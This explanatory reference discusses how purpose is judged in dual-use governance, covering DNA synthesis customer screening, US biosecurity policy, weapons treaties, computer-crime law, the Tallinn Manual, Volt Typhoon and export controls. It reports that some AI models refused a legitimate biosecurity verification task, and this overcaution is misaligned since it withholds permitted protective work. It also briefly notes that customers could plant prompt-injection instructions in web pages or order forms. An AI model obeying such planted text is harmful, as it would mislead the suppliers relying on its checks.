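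Every supplier consulted looks at institutional affiliation, which helps establish that the customer is a real scientist. Suppliers also ask for a written description of the intended use, but customers often write only "research purposes". Even a detailed description may mean little to someone outside the field. At an IBBIS workshop, a participant with a PhD in biomedical engineering tried to assess sequences from a citrus bacterium, a malaria parasite and a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, and said the exercise gave him "new appreciation for the other side".

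The IBBIS forms therefore rely heavily on the customer's institution. If a biosafety officer signs to confirm that the institution has approved the work, the supplier doesn't have to judge the planned use. The officer is better able to judge it, because they can ask the researcher directly and may already know the project. But an approval doesn't list everyone on a project or every sequence they may need, and Carter and colleagues learned that some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process. When a reseller places the order, the supplier may not know who will use the DNA.

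All of this evidence, such as an affiliation or a publication record, is indirect, and it is useful only to the extent that people with harmful purposes lack it. Suppose that 95% of legitimate customers can produce convincing documents and only 10% of malicious ones can. A malicious customer is then 18 times as likely to fail the check as a legitimate one (90% divided by 5%). But if only one in 10,000 of the customers who order sequences of concern is malicious, more than 500 legitimate customers will fail for every malicious one who does. Suppliers therefore have good reason to ask questions before refusing a customer whose documents are weak. Some legitimate customers would also be more likely to fail than others. Suppliers told Carter and colleagues that in parts of sub-Saharan Africa, scientists at established universities commonly write from private email accounts, so a rule that checks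 whether the email address matches the institution would flag them.

Malicious customers with convincing documents are a more serious problem. In 2010, the US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at an Army laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He had died before any trial, and some scientists have questioned the evidence. If the conclusion is right, a DNA supplier would have had no reason to doubt him, because his employer, his publications and his need to work with anthrax were all real. Customer checks are much better at stopping outsiders than insiders. They are still very useful if most would-be attackers are outsiders, and an insider who buys under a real name leaves a record.

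### NIST's twelve orders

NIST has also seen how suppliers treat a real order. It regularly buys pieces of viral genomes to make reference materials for diagnostic tests. In June 2025 it ordered three plasmids (small rings of DNA) containing the regions that tests use to detect mpox, smallpox and related viruses. The supplier flagged the smallpox sequence and put NIST through customer screening. NIST then sent the same order to other suppliers, as plasmids, double-stranded fragments, or both.

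Suppliers processed three of twelve orders without any follow-up, and followed up to some degree on the other nine before providing the sequences. NIST gives three possible reasons for the lack of follow-up: the supplier didn't screen for sequences of concern, it screened and judged the sequences safe, or it found a sequence of concern but recognized NIST as a legitimate customer. NIST doesn't say how many of the three orders each reason explains.

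A customer can't tell these three reasons apart, because in each case the supplier fills the order without asking questions. A supplier that doesn't screen might have shipped to anybody. A supplier that judged the sequences safe may have been right, since the region a test detects is only a small part of a virus. A supplier that recognized NIST knew it was a federal agency with a routine need for viral fragments, so it had reason to trust the customer before the order arrived. That trust saves everyone time, but it may extend to anybody who places an order in NIST's name.

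NIST was a legitimate customer, so filling all twelve orders would have been the right decision. The exercise measured whether suppliers ask questions, but a supplier that asks may still believe a false answer.

### Can an AI system do the checking?

Following up on flagged orders is expensive. According to *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*, many commenters on HHS's draft guidance named manual review of false positives as the greatest cost of screening. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, cite an estimate that for a flagged order, checking the customer costs £73 and screening the sequence costs £0.53. They tested whether language models could do the searches for customer checks more cheaply.

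One paper tested screening with 41 customer profiles based on real researchers around the world, each paired with a simulated order for a protein of concern. Seven of the researchers had no record of work on such sequences, and another seven worked at institutions on US restriction lists. For each customer, a screener had to check whether the person worked at the stated institution, whether it was a genuine life-science organization, whether the email domain belonged to it, and whether the person or institution was on a sanctions list. The screener also looked for past work related to the order. Five AI models screened the customers with web search alone, then again with extra tools, such as direct access to the sanctions list and publication databases. The human baseline came from two of the paper's authors, who know the field but had no training for this task.

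On the first four checks, the best set-up, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the extra tools, made the right choice 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the humans. With 41 profiles, the study could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 10 to 14 percentage points. Checking a customer cost $1.18 with the model, including a person's time to review its report and decide on the order, and $14.04 without it.

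Both kinds of screener made similar mistakes, such as failing to flag personal email addresses used by otherwise reputable researchers in China. The study had to exclude several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, because they often refused the task on biosecurity grounds, even though the task was meant to prevent misuse.

The 90% score measures performance at checking the proxies. Each of the four scored checks can be answered from public records, and none covers what the customer will do with the DNA. Acelas and colleagues didn't evaluate the decision to ship or reject an order, which they think should stay with a person. As far as anyone knows, none of the 41 researchers had a harmful purpose, so the study can't show how many malicious customers would get through.

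A small extra test is more informative about that. The team gave the models a fabricated customer from "PathoSense Labs", whose web address differed only in its ending from that of a real Belgian company with a similar name. All ten set-ups caught most of the other red flags in the profile, but eight accepted the institution, most of them by finding accurate information about the real company and attributing it to the fake one. The test used only one profile, and the models all date from before November 2025, so newer ones may do better. The mistake is still revealing, because the documents were genuine but belonged to another company. Acelas and colleagues also warn that a customer could plant instructions to the model in a web page or an order form.

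### US rules at the end of 2026

Acelas and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no jurisdiction explicitly required DNA suppliers to screen their customers, although the European Union was discussing a proposal. In the US, a 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. A May 2025 executive order called for a replacement within 90 days, and the White House issued one on November 5, 2026, about 15 months late.

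The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, summarizes the new policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. These suppliers must put every order of 50 or more nucleotides through NIST-verified screening, check their customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop synthesizer must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years.

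The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It will then replace the relevant parts of HHS's 2023 guidance, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

Suppliers used to vouch for their own screening, but under the new policy NIST will test it. Sequence screening will be easier to test than customer screening. Carter and colleagues judged in July that standards for customer screening were not yet settled enough to certify suppliers against them. They suggest starting with a short list of warning signs that should always prompt questions, such as a customer who tries to stay anonymous.

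The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could close that gap, but neither had passed when NTI wrote on November 12. NTI wants Congress to merge them and pass the combined bill early in the next session, which begins in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

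Biosecurity researchers who welcomed the policy also see technical gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that a buyer could split an order into short pieces and spread them over several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarizes both comments in Chinese from *Science*, where they first appeared. Split orders are a problem for both sequence screening and customer screening, because a supplier that sees only harmless fragments has no reason to question the customer.

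### Treaties that ban a purpose

HHS's phrase about a peaceful purpose resembles the wording of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, whose members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A state that grows anthrax bacteria for a weapon therefore breaks the treaty, though a vaccine maker can legally keep the same strain. Because the ban depends on purpose rather than a list of germs, it also covers agents that nobody had discovered or designed in 1972. This can also make a violation hard to prove, and the convention has no inspectorate to look for one.

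The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also defines weapons by purpose. Toxic chemicals and their precursors count as chemical weapons unless the owner intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack. The exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", which an outsider can check. A laboratory that says it needs a nerve agent to test antidotes can justify a few grams. Several tonnes would be such strong evidence of a weapons programme that an outsider could reject the explanation without knowing the director's intentions. A small quantity is much weaker evidence of a permitted purpose, because a weapons programme in its early stages also needs only a few grams.

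Routine inspections are based on the treaty's three schedules of chemicals, which are sorted mainly by how dangerous the chemicals are and how much industry uses them. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some inks and dyes and also a precursor of mustard gas. A government must declare any plant that makes more than a tonne of it in a year, and a plant that makes more than ten tonnes is open to routine inspection. Inspectors can then compare the amounts on site with the plant's records and its stated business.

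These lists determine where inspectors routinely look, but the ban also covers chemicals that aren't on them. Chlorine is not listed, because the world uses huge amounts of it to treat water and make plastics. It becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses it to poison people. The purpose is then obvious, but it is too late to prevent the attack. For example, investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the treaty, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine on the town of Saraqib in February 2018.

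DNA suppliers check orders against a list of sequences to determine which customers they need to question. They then decide whether to ship an order by using their judgment about the customer.

### Research that is risky whatever its purpose

US policy on dual-use research depends less on purpose. In 2011 two teams of scientists reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. They wanted to know whether the virus could cause a human pandemic, and few people doubted their motives. Critics worried that the altered virus might escape or that someone else might copy the work.

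The government's 2024 policy on such research begins with two lists, one of agents and toxins and one of nine experimental outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. If a project involves a listed agent or toxin and could reasonably lead to a listed outcome, the institution and the funding agency assess whether the results could do serious harm with little or no modification. If so, the project needs a plan to reduce the risk.

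The researcher's good intentions don't exempt a project, since the danger comes from accidents or from what other people could do with the results. Reviewers therefore avoid the hardest question a DNA supplier faces, which is whether the customer's intentions are good. But they still have to predict how strangers might use knowledge that doesn't exist yet, and a risky experiment outside the policy's lists may get no review.

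The executive order of May 2025 also called for this policy to be replaced within 120 days. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the order, federal agencies must suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, until the new version is complete. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service still could not determine whether the government had revised or replaced the 2024 policy, according to Legis1.

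## How does the law on cyber operations treat purpose?

The weapons treaties ban a chemical or a microbe based on what its owner intends to use it for, but most computer-crime law starts with whether access was authorized. In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which dates from the 1980s, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. Federal appeals courts disagreed for years about whether this covers people who have permission to use a computer but use it for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court settled most of that disagreement in 2021, in a case where the user's purpose was clear.

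### The sergeant's paid search

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked a local man, Andrew Albo, for a loan. Albo recorded him and complained to the sheriff's office. The FBI used Albo to find out what Van Buren would do for money, and Albo offered him about $5,000 to look up a woman's licence plate in a police database. According to IPWatchdog (2021), the search was meant to show whether she was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search with his own valid login.

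His department let officers use the database only for police work, and the US Supreme Court majority accepted in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that he "plainly flouted" this policy. Prosecutors also said he had been trained on improper uses and had admitted to investigators that he knew he was doing wrong, according to the law firm Wiley's *U.S. Supreme Court to Consider Whether Violating Terms of Service Is Computer Hacking*. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and the appeals court upheld the conviction.

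In the database's log, the search would have looked like an officer's routine license plate check. The payment and the conversation with Albo made it corrupt, and both happened outside the database.

The legal argument was about the word "so". A person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information that they are "not entitled so to obtain". The government read "so" as covering the circumstances, including the purpose. On the government's reading, Van Buren was entitled to look up plates for police work but not for cash. His lawyers read "so" as "by using the computer", rather than by phoning a colleague or pulling a paper file. On their reading, anyone who may open a record on the computer for one purpose doesn't commit this offence by opening it for another.

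Six of the nine justices agreed with Van Buren. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion describes authorization as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or can't enter a computer or an area within it. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) illustrates this with two folders. An employee who is allowed to open Folder Y doesn't violate this provision by opening it for a prohibited purpose, but one who gets into the off-limits Folder X may violate it even with good motives.

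The history of the statute also helped Van Buren. An early version expressly mentioned using access for purposes that the authorization didn't cover, and Congress removed that language in 1986. The majority also worried that the government's reading would criminalize "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity" (quoted in a Federalist Society summary). Many employers allow work computers to be used only for work, so under that reading an employee who read the news on one at lunch would be committing a federal crime.

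This worry arose in the prosecution of Lori Drew, which *Gates of Computer Trespass* (Zhao, 2022) describes. Drew had made a fake MySpace account to spy on her daughter's friends. MySpace required users to give accurate personal information, and prosecutors charged her with a federal computer crime for breaking that rule. The judge rejected this use of the statute.

The majority rejected a purpose test because private companies decide which purposes their computers are for, often in documents that few people read, and the test would have let prosecutors enforce any of those decisions. That problem would remain even if an overseer knew a person's purpose with certainty, so the objection did not depend on purpose being hard to prove. Van Buren's purpose was about as clear as a purpose can be, since the FBI had arranged the whole transaction.

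Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the three dissenters, thought the majority had misunderstood what it means to be entitled to something. He gave the example of a parking valet, who may use the key to drive a customer's car to the garage but not to take it for a joyride. Similarly, a person with permission to enter land for one purpose can be a trespasser if they enter it for another. This is a convincing description of how people normally lend things, but the permitted purpose is not always as clear as it is with a valet. A clerk may not know whether the office computer may be used to check train times.

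In a similar English case, two police officers had colleagues look up cars on the national police computer for private reasons. A court held in 1997 that this wasn't unauthorized access. The House of Lords later criticised part of the court's reasoning but thought the result was probably right.

### What counts as a gate?

The gate test is easiest to apply when the gate is a password. Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work the Court cited, points out in *Focusing the CFAA in Van Buren* (Kerr, 2021) that the Court never explained what else counts as a gate, or how a user can tell when one is closed. In a footnote, the justices left open whether a written rule could be a gate. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an employer who forbids staff to open the "games" folder but doesn't lock it. If the written rule is a gate, opening that folder to play solitaire could again be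 a crime, as long as the rule bans opening the folder rather than using the computer for a particular purpose.

Kerr's answer is an authentication test, under which a person breaks the law only by getting past a check meant to admit some users and keep out others. Zhao proposes a "double-door" test that includes both a code barrier and user authentication. In 2022 a federal appeals court reasoned similarly in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a dispute over a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles. The court thought that a web page open to everyone probably has no barrier to access.

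Under a strict authentication test, all four of the identical port scans at the start of this reference, including the thief's, would probably be lawful under this part of the CFAA, because a port scan doesn't get past a login. The thief would violate this law only at the next step, by breaking in. This result is good for Shadowserver, which scans the whole internet every day.

Technical barriers can be ambiguous too. Aaron Swartz, a research fellow at Harvard, connected his laptop to MIT's network in a closet and downloaded millions of academic articles from the database JSTOR, which he wanted to make public. Prosecutors charged him under the CFAA, and he died before his trial. Zhao argues that Swartz would not have broken the law on the narrow reading, since his fellowship entitled him to use JSTOR. But MIT had blocked his computer's addresses, and he kept downloading. If such a block is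 a gate, he may have gone around it, and his public-spirited motive wouldn't have helped him.

The gate test mainly lets insiders through. Zhao cites a survey of CFAA litigation in which 29% of the criminal cases involved government computer systems. More than half of the defendants in those cases were government employees with valid credentials, most often police. At oral argument in *Van Buren*, Justice Samuel Alito asked about an employee in a bank's fraud department who uses customers' details for crime. Under the Court's ruling, such an employee doesn't violate this part of the CFAA merely by opening records that they may open for work.

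Other laws may still apply. The Congressional Research Service lists federal statutes on trade secrets, wire fraud, espionage and medical privacy. Several of these depend on what the person intends, but each covers a particular wrong, such as cheating someone out of property. A prosecutor has to prove that specific intention and can't just point to a workplace policy. An insider whose misuse fits none of these laws may lose their job but face no federal charge.

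### Research in good faith

In May 2022, a year after *Van Buren*, the US Justice Department adopted a policy under which purpose does matter. It told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA cases against people doing good-faith security research. These researchers break into computer systems to find out whether they are secure, sometimes without asking the owner first.

The policy's definition has three parts. The person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. They must do it in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. And they must use what they learn primarily to make the class of devices or services the computer belongs to, or the people who use them, safer.

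Only the first part is directly about a state of mind. An investigator can check the second from what the person did, for example whether they tested the flaw on their own account or downloaded a million real ones. Evidence for the third comes later, when the researcher either reports the flaw or tries to sell it. The department gives the example of someone who finds a flaw in order to extort the owner, and says that calling this research doesn't make it good-faith research. This is a reasonable way to test a claimed purpose, because a thief would have to give up most of the theft to satisfy the second and third parts.

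The policy has less legal force than a defence written into the statute. It guides federal prosecutors but gives defendants no right they can enforce in court, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies that sue. Researchers therefore depend on the department's future judgment as well as their own good conduct.

### Tools that can attack or defend

Laws against hacking tools have to deal with purpose before anyone has used the tool. The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime requires countries that join it to outlaw making or supplying programs "designed or adapted primarily" for committing computer crimes. This is an offense only if the maker or supplier also intends the program to be used for such a crime. Another clause protects tools for authorized testing and for defending computers.

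The drafters' official commentary explains why they chose "primarily". They considered covering only tools with no use except crime, but thought this would be nearly impossible to prove in court. They also considered and rejected covering every tool and relying on the supplier's intention alone. The compromise requires evidence about both the tool and the person. A prosecutor who has a suspicious email from the developer of an ordinary network scanner would still need evidence about the scanner's design.

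Britain's law on tools is broader. Section 3A, a later addition to the Computer Misuse Act 1990, covers anyone who makes or supplies an article intending it to be used in a computer crime. It also covers anyone who supplies an article "believing that it is likely to be used" in one, and the tool need not be designed mainly for crime. A developer who releases a free scanning program can be certain that some of its users are criminals. Whether the developer believes misuse is "likely" depends on whether the question is about all the downloads together or any one of them. If one download in 1,000 is for crime, misuse is almost certain among 10,000 downloads but very unlikely for any particular one.

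Guidance for British prosecutors deals with this by having them consider the tool's market, for example whether it is widely used for legitimate purposes and sold through ordinary channels. This approach protects popular tools much better than new ones. The Earl of Erroll, a member of the House of Lords, remembered the tools offence as an uncomfortable compromise. He complained in a January 2025 debate, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), that it had left "no defence against being a good guy".

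### Britain's proposed defence

The basic offence in the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* (1990) is unauthorized access. The person must have intended to get access and known that they had no permission, but they need not have meant any harm. Purpose matters for more serious offences, because a person who breaks in to commit a further crime, such as fraud, faces a longer sentence.

Section 3ZA, the most serious offence, covers unauthorized acts that cause serious damage or create a significant risk of it. The person must intend the damage or be reckless about it, so the prosecution does not have to prove that damage was the aim. In July 2026 a London court sentenced Owen Flowers and Thalha Jubair to five and a half years each under this section for their 2024 attack on Transport for London. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the attack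 cost TfL an estimated £29 million in damage and £10 million in lost income, and that this was only the second conviction under the section.

The complaint about the Act concerns the other end of the scale, where people with good purposes commit the basic offence. John Child, a criminal law professor at the University of Birmingham, gave evidence on this to a parliamentary committee in February 2026 (TheyWorkForYou, *Examination of Witness*, 2026). An MP asked him whether the law needed changing, given that prosecutors would never think it in the public interest to charge a helpful researcher. Child replied that the offence does harm even if nobody is prosecuted, because its existence makes insurance difficult, pushes work to other countries, and discourages researchers from telling the authorities what they did. The government can't easily ask an industry for itemised reports of its useful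 work while that work is a crime.

Child prefers a defence that would require accused researchers to prove, against an objective standard, that they had acted in the public interest. This would put the burden on the person who has the evidence, since an honest researcher usually has notes, emails to the owner and perhaps a written scope for the test. Child thinks it "almost ridiculous" that the bad actors whom the authorities identify could meet such a standard. That seems right for a ransomware gang, but it is less obvious for someone who finds a security hole, copies some data as proof, and hasn't yet decided whether to report the hole or sell it.

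The government has moved toward a much narrower defence. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at protection for researchers who "meet certain safeguards", Computer Weekly reported. Two amendments to a cyber security bill would have changed the Act sooner, but their sponsors withdrew them in February 2026 after ministers gave assurances, according to *Latest News* from the CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for the change. In May the government promised to update the Act in a National Security Bill.

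The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* describes the safeguards, based on accounts from people briefed on the plans. The defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems. The researcher would have to do the work personally and stop on finding a vulnerability, without confirming that it was real. The researcher would also have to be a British national accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council. About 300 people have that accreditation, or 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 who work in the sector.

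These conditions are easy to check, and none of them is about purpose. They resemble the DNA supplier's questions about a customer's institution, except that they would exclude nearly everyone with a good purpose. The Record reports that the government worries a broader defence would give malicious people legal cover, which is a real risk. The industry replies that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the US have less restrictive rules and that none of them has reported trouble prosecuting criminals as a result. It is also unclear whether a test that an AI system carries out would count as the researcher's own.

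The Home Office told The Record that it was still refining the proposal. In a later Lords debate, peers again asked for reform, and the CyberUp Campaign called the National Security Bill that is supposed to contain it "forthcoming".

The same reforms include Cybercrime Risk Orders, which would let the authorities restrict people before there is enough evidence to prosecute them. Paul Foster of the National Crime Agency told reporters that such an order could have led to Flowers being arrested earlier. Flowers was 17 when police arrested him, and he broke his bail twice. The government expects to introduce the orders in late 2027 or early 2028, according to Poireault. Unlike a criminal trial, they would require a forecast of what someone will do next.

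### When a state breaks in

Governments also break into each other's computers, sometimes to read what is on the network and sometimes to be able to damage it or switch it off. Spies and saboteurs both have to get in, steal passwords, learn how the network is laid out and stay hidden, so they may do the same things for months.

In December 2015, intruders cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by remotely opening circuit breakers at three electricity companies. They had been in the companies' networks for at least six months, stealing logins and studying how the operators controlled the grid. For most of that time a defender who found them could reasonably have taken them for spies.

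The intruders' own government may also not have decided whether to use the access. According to a 2016 *New York Times* report, the US had prepared a plan called Nitro Zeus to disable Iran's air defences, communications and parts of its power grid if nuclear diplomacy failed and war followed. Preparing for it included placing implants in Iranian networks. The diplomacy succeeded, and the US shelved the plan. Someone who had found one of those implants could have learned that it was meant to cut off the power if there was a war, but not whether anyone would ever use it.

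The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is the best-known attempt to apply international law to cyber operations. A group of international lawyers wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. It isn't a treaty, and states don't have to follow it, but government lawyers often consult it.

Under the manual, a cyber operation is a use of force, which the UN Charter generally prohibits, if its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would be a use of force. A cyber operation that destroyed a dam's controls and flooded a valley would qualify, because bombing the dam would. For less obvious cases, the experts list factors that states are likely to consider. The most important is how severe the harm is, and others include how quickly and directly it follows, how deeply the operation intrudes, and whether it has a military character.

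The experts considered a spying operation that unexpectedly causes serious damage to another country's infrastructure. Most of them thought this could be an armed attack, the most serious category, which gives the victim a right to defend itself by force. In their view, the classification depended only on the operation's scale and effects, not on the spies' intention.

Under the manual's Rule 32, peacetime cyber espionage by a state does not in itself violate international law, although the method might. For example, spies who damage the computers they are reading may violate the other state's sovereignty. On this view, a state could steal every secret in a ministry without violating international law, even though the people who did it would be committing a crime under the law of the ministry's country.

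Purpose matters more in the rules on self-defence than in those discussed so far. The manual allows a state to act against an imminent armed attack, and the experts considered malware that an enemy has planted and can trigger remotely. If the enemy is only acquiring the ability to attack one day, the attack is not imminent. If the enemy has decided to use the malware, the attack becomes imminent when the victim must act or lose its chance to defend itself effectively. The same malware on the same machine may therefore justify a forceful response or not, depending on whether the enemy has decided to use it. The experts admitted that the distinction is often difficult to draw in practice, and they would judge the victim by whether its assessment was reasonable.

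In the law of armed conflict, which applies once a war has begun, "purpose" instead means what an object's owner intends to do with it later. Armies may attack only military objectives. Under a 1977 treaty, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an object qualifies if attacking it offers a definite military advantage and it contributes effectively to military action by its "nature, location, purpose or use", where "use" means what the object does now.

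A civilian data centre could become a military objective by purpose if the enemy's army had arranged to move its command system there next week. An attacker would have to infer that plan, perhaps from a contract or an intercepted order. The mere possibility of military use isn't enough, since nearly any computer could be useful to an army. The Protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. When in doubt whether something normally civilian, such as a school, is making an effective contribution to military action, they must presume that it isn't.

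### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had broken into infrastructure organizations in Guam and elsewhere in the US. Guam has large American military bases that would matter in a war over Taiwan. Microsoft wrote that the group typically focuses on espionage. It also judged, with moderate confidence, that the group was using this campaign to develop the ability to disrupt communications between the US and Asia during a future crisis.

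Nine months later, US agencies were more certain. On February 7, 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the FBI published an advisory with partners including agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The group had compromised organizations in communications, energy, transport and water, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The US agencies wrote that its choice of targets and pattern of behaviour were "not consistent with traditional cyber espionage or intelligence gathering operations". They assessed with high confidence that it was positioning itself to reach the equipment that runs physical processes, in order to disrupt those processes in a crisis or war.

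The argument from targets was that some victims had little worth spying on. A foreign intelligence service has obvious reasons to read a defence ministry's email, but fewer to spend years inside a small water utility's network.

The agencies inferred the group's purpose from several aspects of its behaviour. After getting in, the group did little except explore and keep its access, which suggested to the agencies that it wanted to be there later. It repeatedly stole the database that holds a network's passwords, in one case from the same victim over four years, which would keep its stolen logins current. It also took diagrams and documents about switchgear and control systems. At a water utility, the intruders spent nine months moving through the network and reached a server next to the control equipment, where they had access to saved connection settings for water treatment plants, wells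 and an electrical substation.

A defender would have learned very little from the individual commands, because Volt Typhoon mostly used the administration tools already on its victims' machines, a technique known as living off the land. An overseer who classified each command by type would have seen routine maintenance.

China denied all of this. Its foreign ministry called the 2023 accusations disinformation. In April 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published a report arguing that Volt Typhoon was a ransomware gang, and that US agencies had invented the state connection to get money from Congress. Later reports from the center accused the US of disguising its own hacking as other countries'. China was mostly disputing who was responsible. Even if the center had been right about that, it would still have had to explain why a ransomware gang would stay in a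 water utility's network for months without demanding a ransom.

In March 2025 the security company Dragos described an intrusion at the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a small public utility in Massachusetts. The intruders had been there for more than 300 days and had collected information about operating procedures and the layout of the grid. This later evidence fits the agencies' account, though a military intelligence service would also collect maps of a grid.

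In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December, a Chinese official had linked the infrastructure intrusions to US support for Taiwan. Its sources were people familiar with the meeting, and they said the American delegation took the remarks as an indirect admission and a warning. If the report is accurate, the remarks are stronger evidence of purpose than anything on the water utility's servers. But they were indirect, and a government that wants to deter the US could benefit from letting it believe the worst about the intrusions' purpose.

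Kristina Walter, an NSA official, said in July 2025 that the campaign had failed in its aim of staying hidden in American networks for a long time, though she could speak only for the intrusions that someone had found.

### From the target to the purpose

How strongly a target indicates an intruder's purpose depends on how often each kind of intruder would choose it. As an invented example, suppose an analyst initially thinks that one in ten of a state's long intrusions is preparation for disruption and the rest are spying. If small water utilities are 20 times as common among the targets of preparation as among those of spying, finding an intruder in one changes the odds of preparation from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of about 69%. An odd target can therefore be strong evidence and still leave a lot of doubt, in this case about a 31% chance that the intruder is spying.

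A break-in at a telephone company would be much weaker evidence of purpose. Another Chinese group, which Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, broke into large US telecoms companies and took call records and some officials' communications. US agencies described this as espionage. Volt Typhoon's victims also included communications companies, so the sector alone isn't enough to distinguish espionage from preparation for sabotage.

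The intruder's behaviour adds evidence, but this evidence overlaps with that from the choice of target. If stealing only control-system diagrams were five times as probable when the purpose is preparation, and this were independent of the target, the probability of preparation would rise to about 92%. But any intruder in a small water utility will find few interesting files except diagrams of the waterworks. After the analyst allows for the target, the ratio may be only two, which gives a probability of about 82%.

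The choice of target may also be partly accidental. Volt Typhoon often got in through known flaws in routers, firewalls and other internet-facing devices, and a group that entered every network with a vulnerable device would end up in some small utilities whatever its purpose. The long stay is better evidence of purpose than the entry, because intruders who arrived by luck and found nothing worth reading would probably leave, and these intruders returned for years.

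In US intelligence writing, confidence describes the quality of the evidence behind a judgment, and analysts are supposed to state the probability separately. The agencies' phrase "high confidence" is therefore not a probability either. The agencies may also have had secret evidence, such as intercepted messages, that outsiders can't weigh.

The public evidence makes a good case that Volt Typhoon wanted to be able to disrupt American infrastructure. It makes a weaker case that China had decided to do so, which is what matters under the Tallinn Manual's test of imminence. The two purposes can also coexist, since the water utility's diagrams would help a planner decide whether an attack is worthwhile and help an operator carry it out.

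### Permission, effects and what gets through

Legal rules based on permission or effects have practical advantages over rules based on motive. A system's owner can usually say who had permission, and an honest user can look it up beforehand. Effects leave evidence that the victim and outside experts can examine without relying on the attacker's account. Governments that distrust each other will rarely agree about motives, but they may agree that a power outage occurred. Both kinds of rule also leave officials less room to decide cases on suspicion.

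Each kind of rule leaves different gaps. A rule based on permission lets through an insider with a valid login, as *Van Buren* showed, and catches a well-meaning researcher who has no permission. A rule based on effects rarely applies until an operation causes damage or disruption. The 2024 advisory on Volt Typhoon described intrusions that had given the group access to control systems, with no reported disruption. Under the manual's scale-and-effects test, those intrusions are very unlikely to be a use of force. Voluntary norms that UN members endorsed in 2015 ask states not to intentionally damage other countries' critical infrastructure, but they don't clearly cover acquiring the means to do so.

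Some governments would close this gap with a rule based on permission. In 2024 the African Union adopted the position that it is unlawful for a state to access computer infrastructure on another state's territory without authorization, however little harm it causes. Volt Typhoon's intrusions would break that rule whether they were for spying or sabotage. So would nearly all remote espionage against computers abroad, which is one reason states with large intelligence services are unlikely to accept it. The US holds that remote operations on computers in another country do not in themselves violate international law.

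Defenders can act against an intrusion without knowing its purpose. In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, deleted malware from hundreds of American home and office routers that Volt Typhoon had been using to hide its traffic. The deletion was justified whether the group wanted to read files or cut off the water, because it had no right to be on the routers. The purpose matters more for later decisions, such as whether a water utility should practise running its pumps by hand.

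## What can export end-use checks establish?

A machine tool can cut metal for twenty years after it leaves the factory, so a government concerned about what the machine will make has to decide mostly in advance whether to allow the sale. It can gather more evidence than a DNA supplier can, because its officials can visit the buyer before the sale and again once the machine is running. Under US export law, officials use both kinds of visit, but they first settle as many cases as they can by type.

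### Lists, and rules for everything else

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Commerce Control List, which covers dual-use goods, software and technology. Most entries are technical. Those for machine tools depend on such things as how many axes the machine can move at once under computer control and how precisely it returns to the same position. A machine that coordinates five axes and repeats a position to within about a thousandth of a millimetre is probably on the list. Such a machine can make turbine blades and hip implants, and also missile parts. An engineer can classify it from the specification sheet without knowing who wants to buy it. Whether the sale needs a licence then depends largely on the destination.

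Sellers sometimes lie about the type of goods they are exporting. In the early 1980s, a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, sold the Soviet Union nine-axis milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, but its export papers described much simpler machines. Someone at a trading company involved in the deal exposed it, but an inspector could also have discovered the lie by examining the machines before they were shipped.

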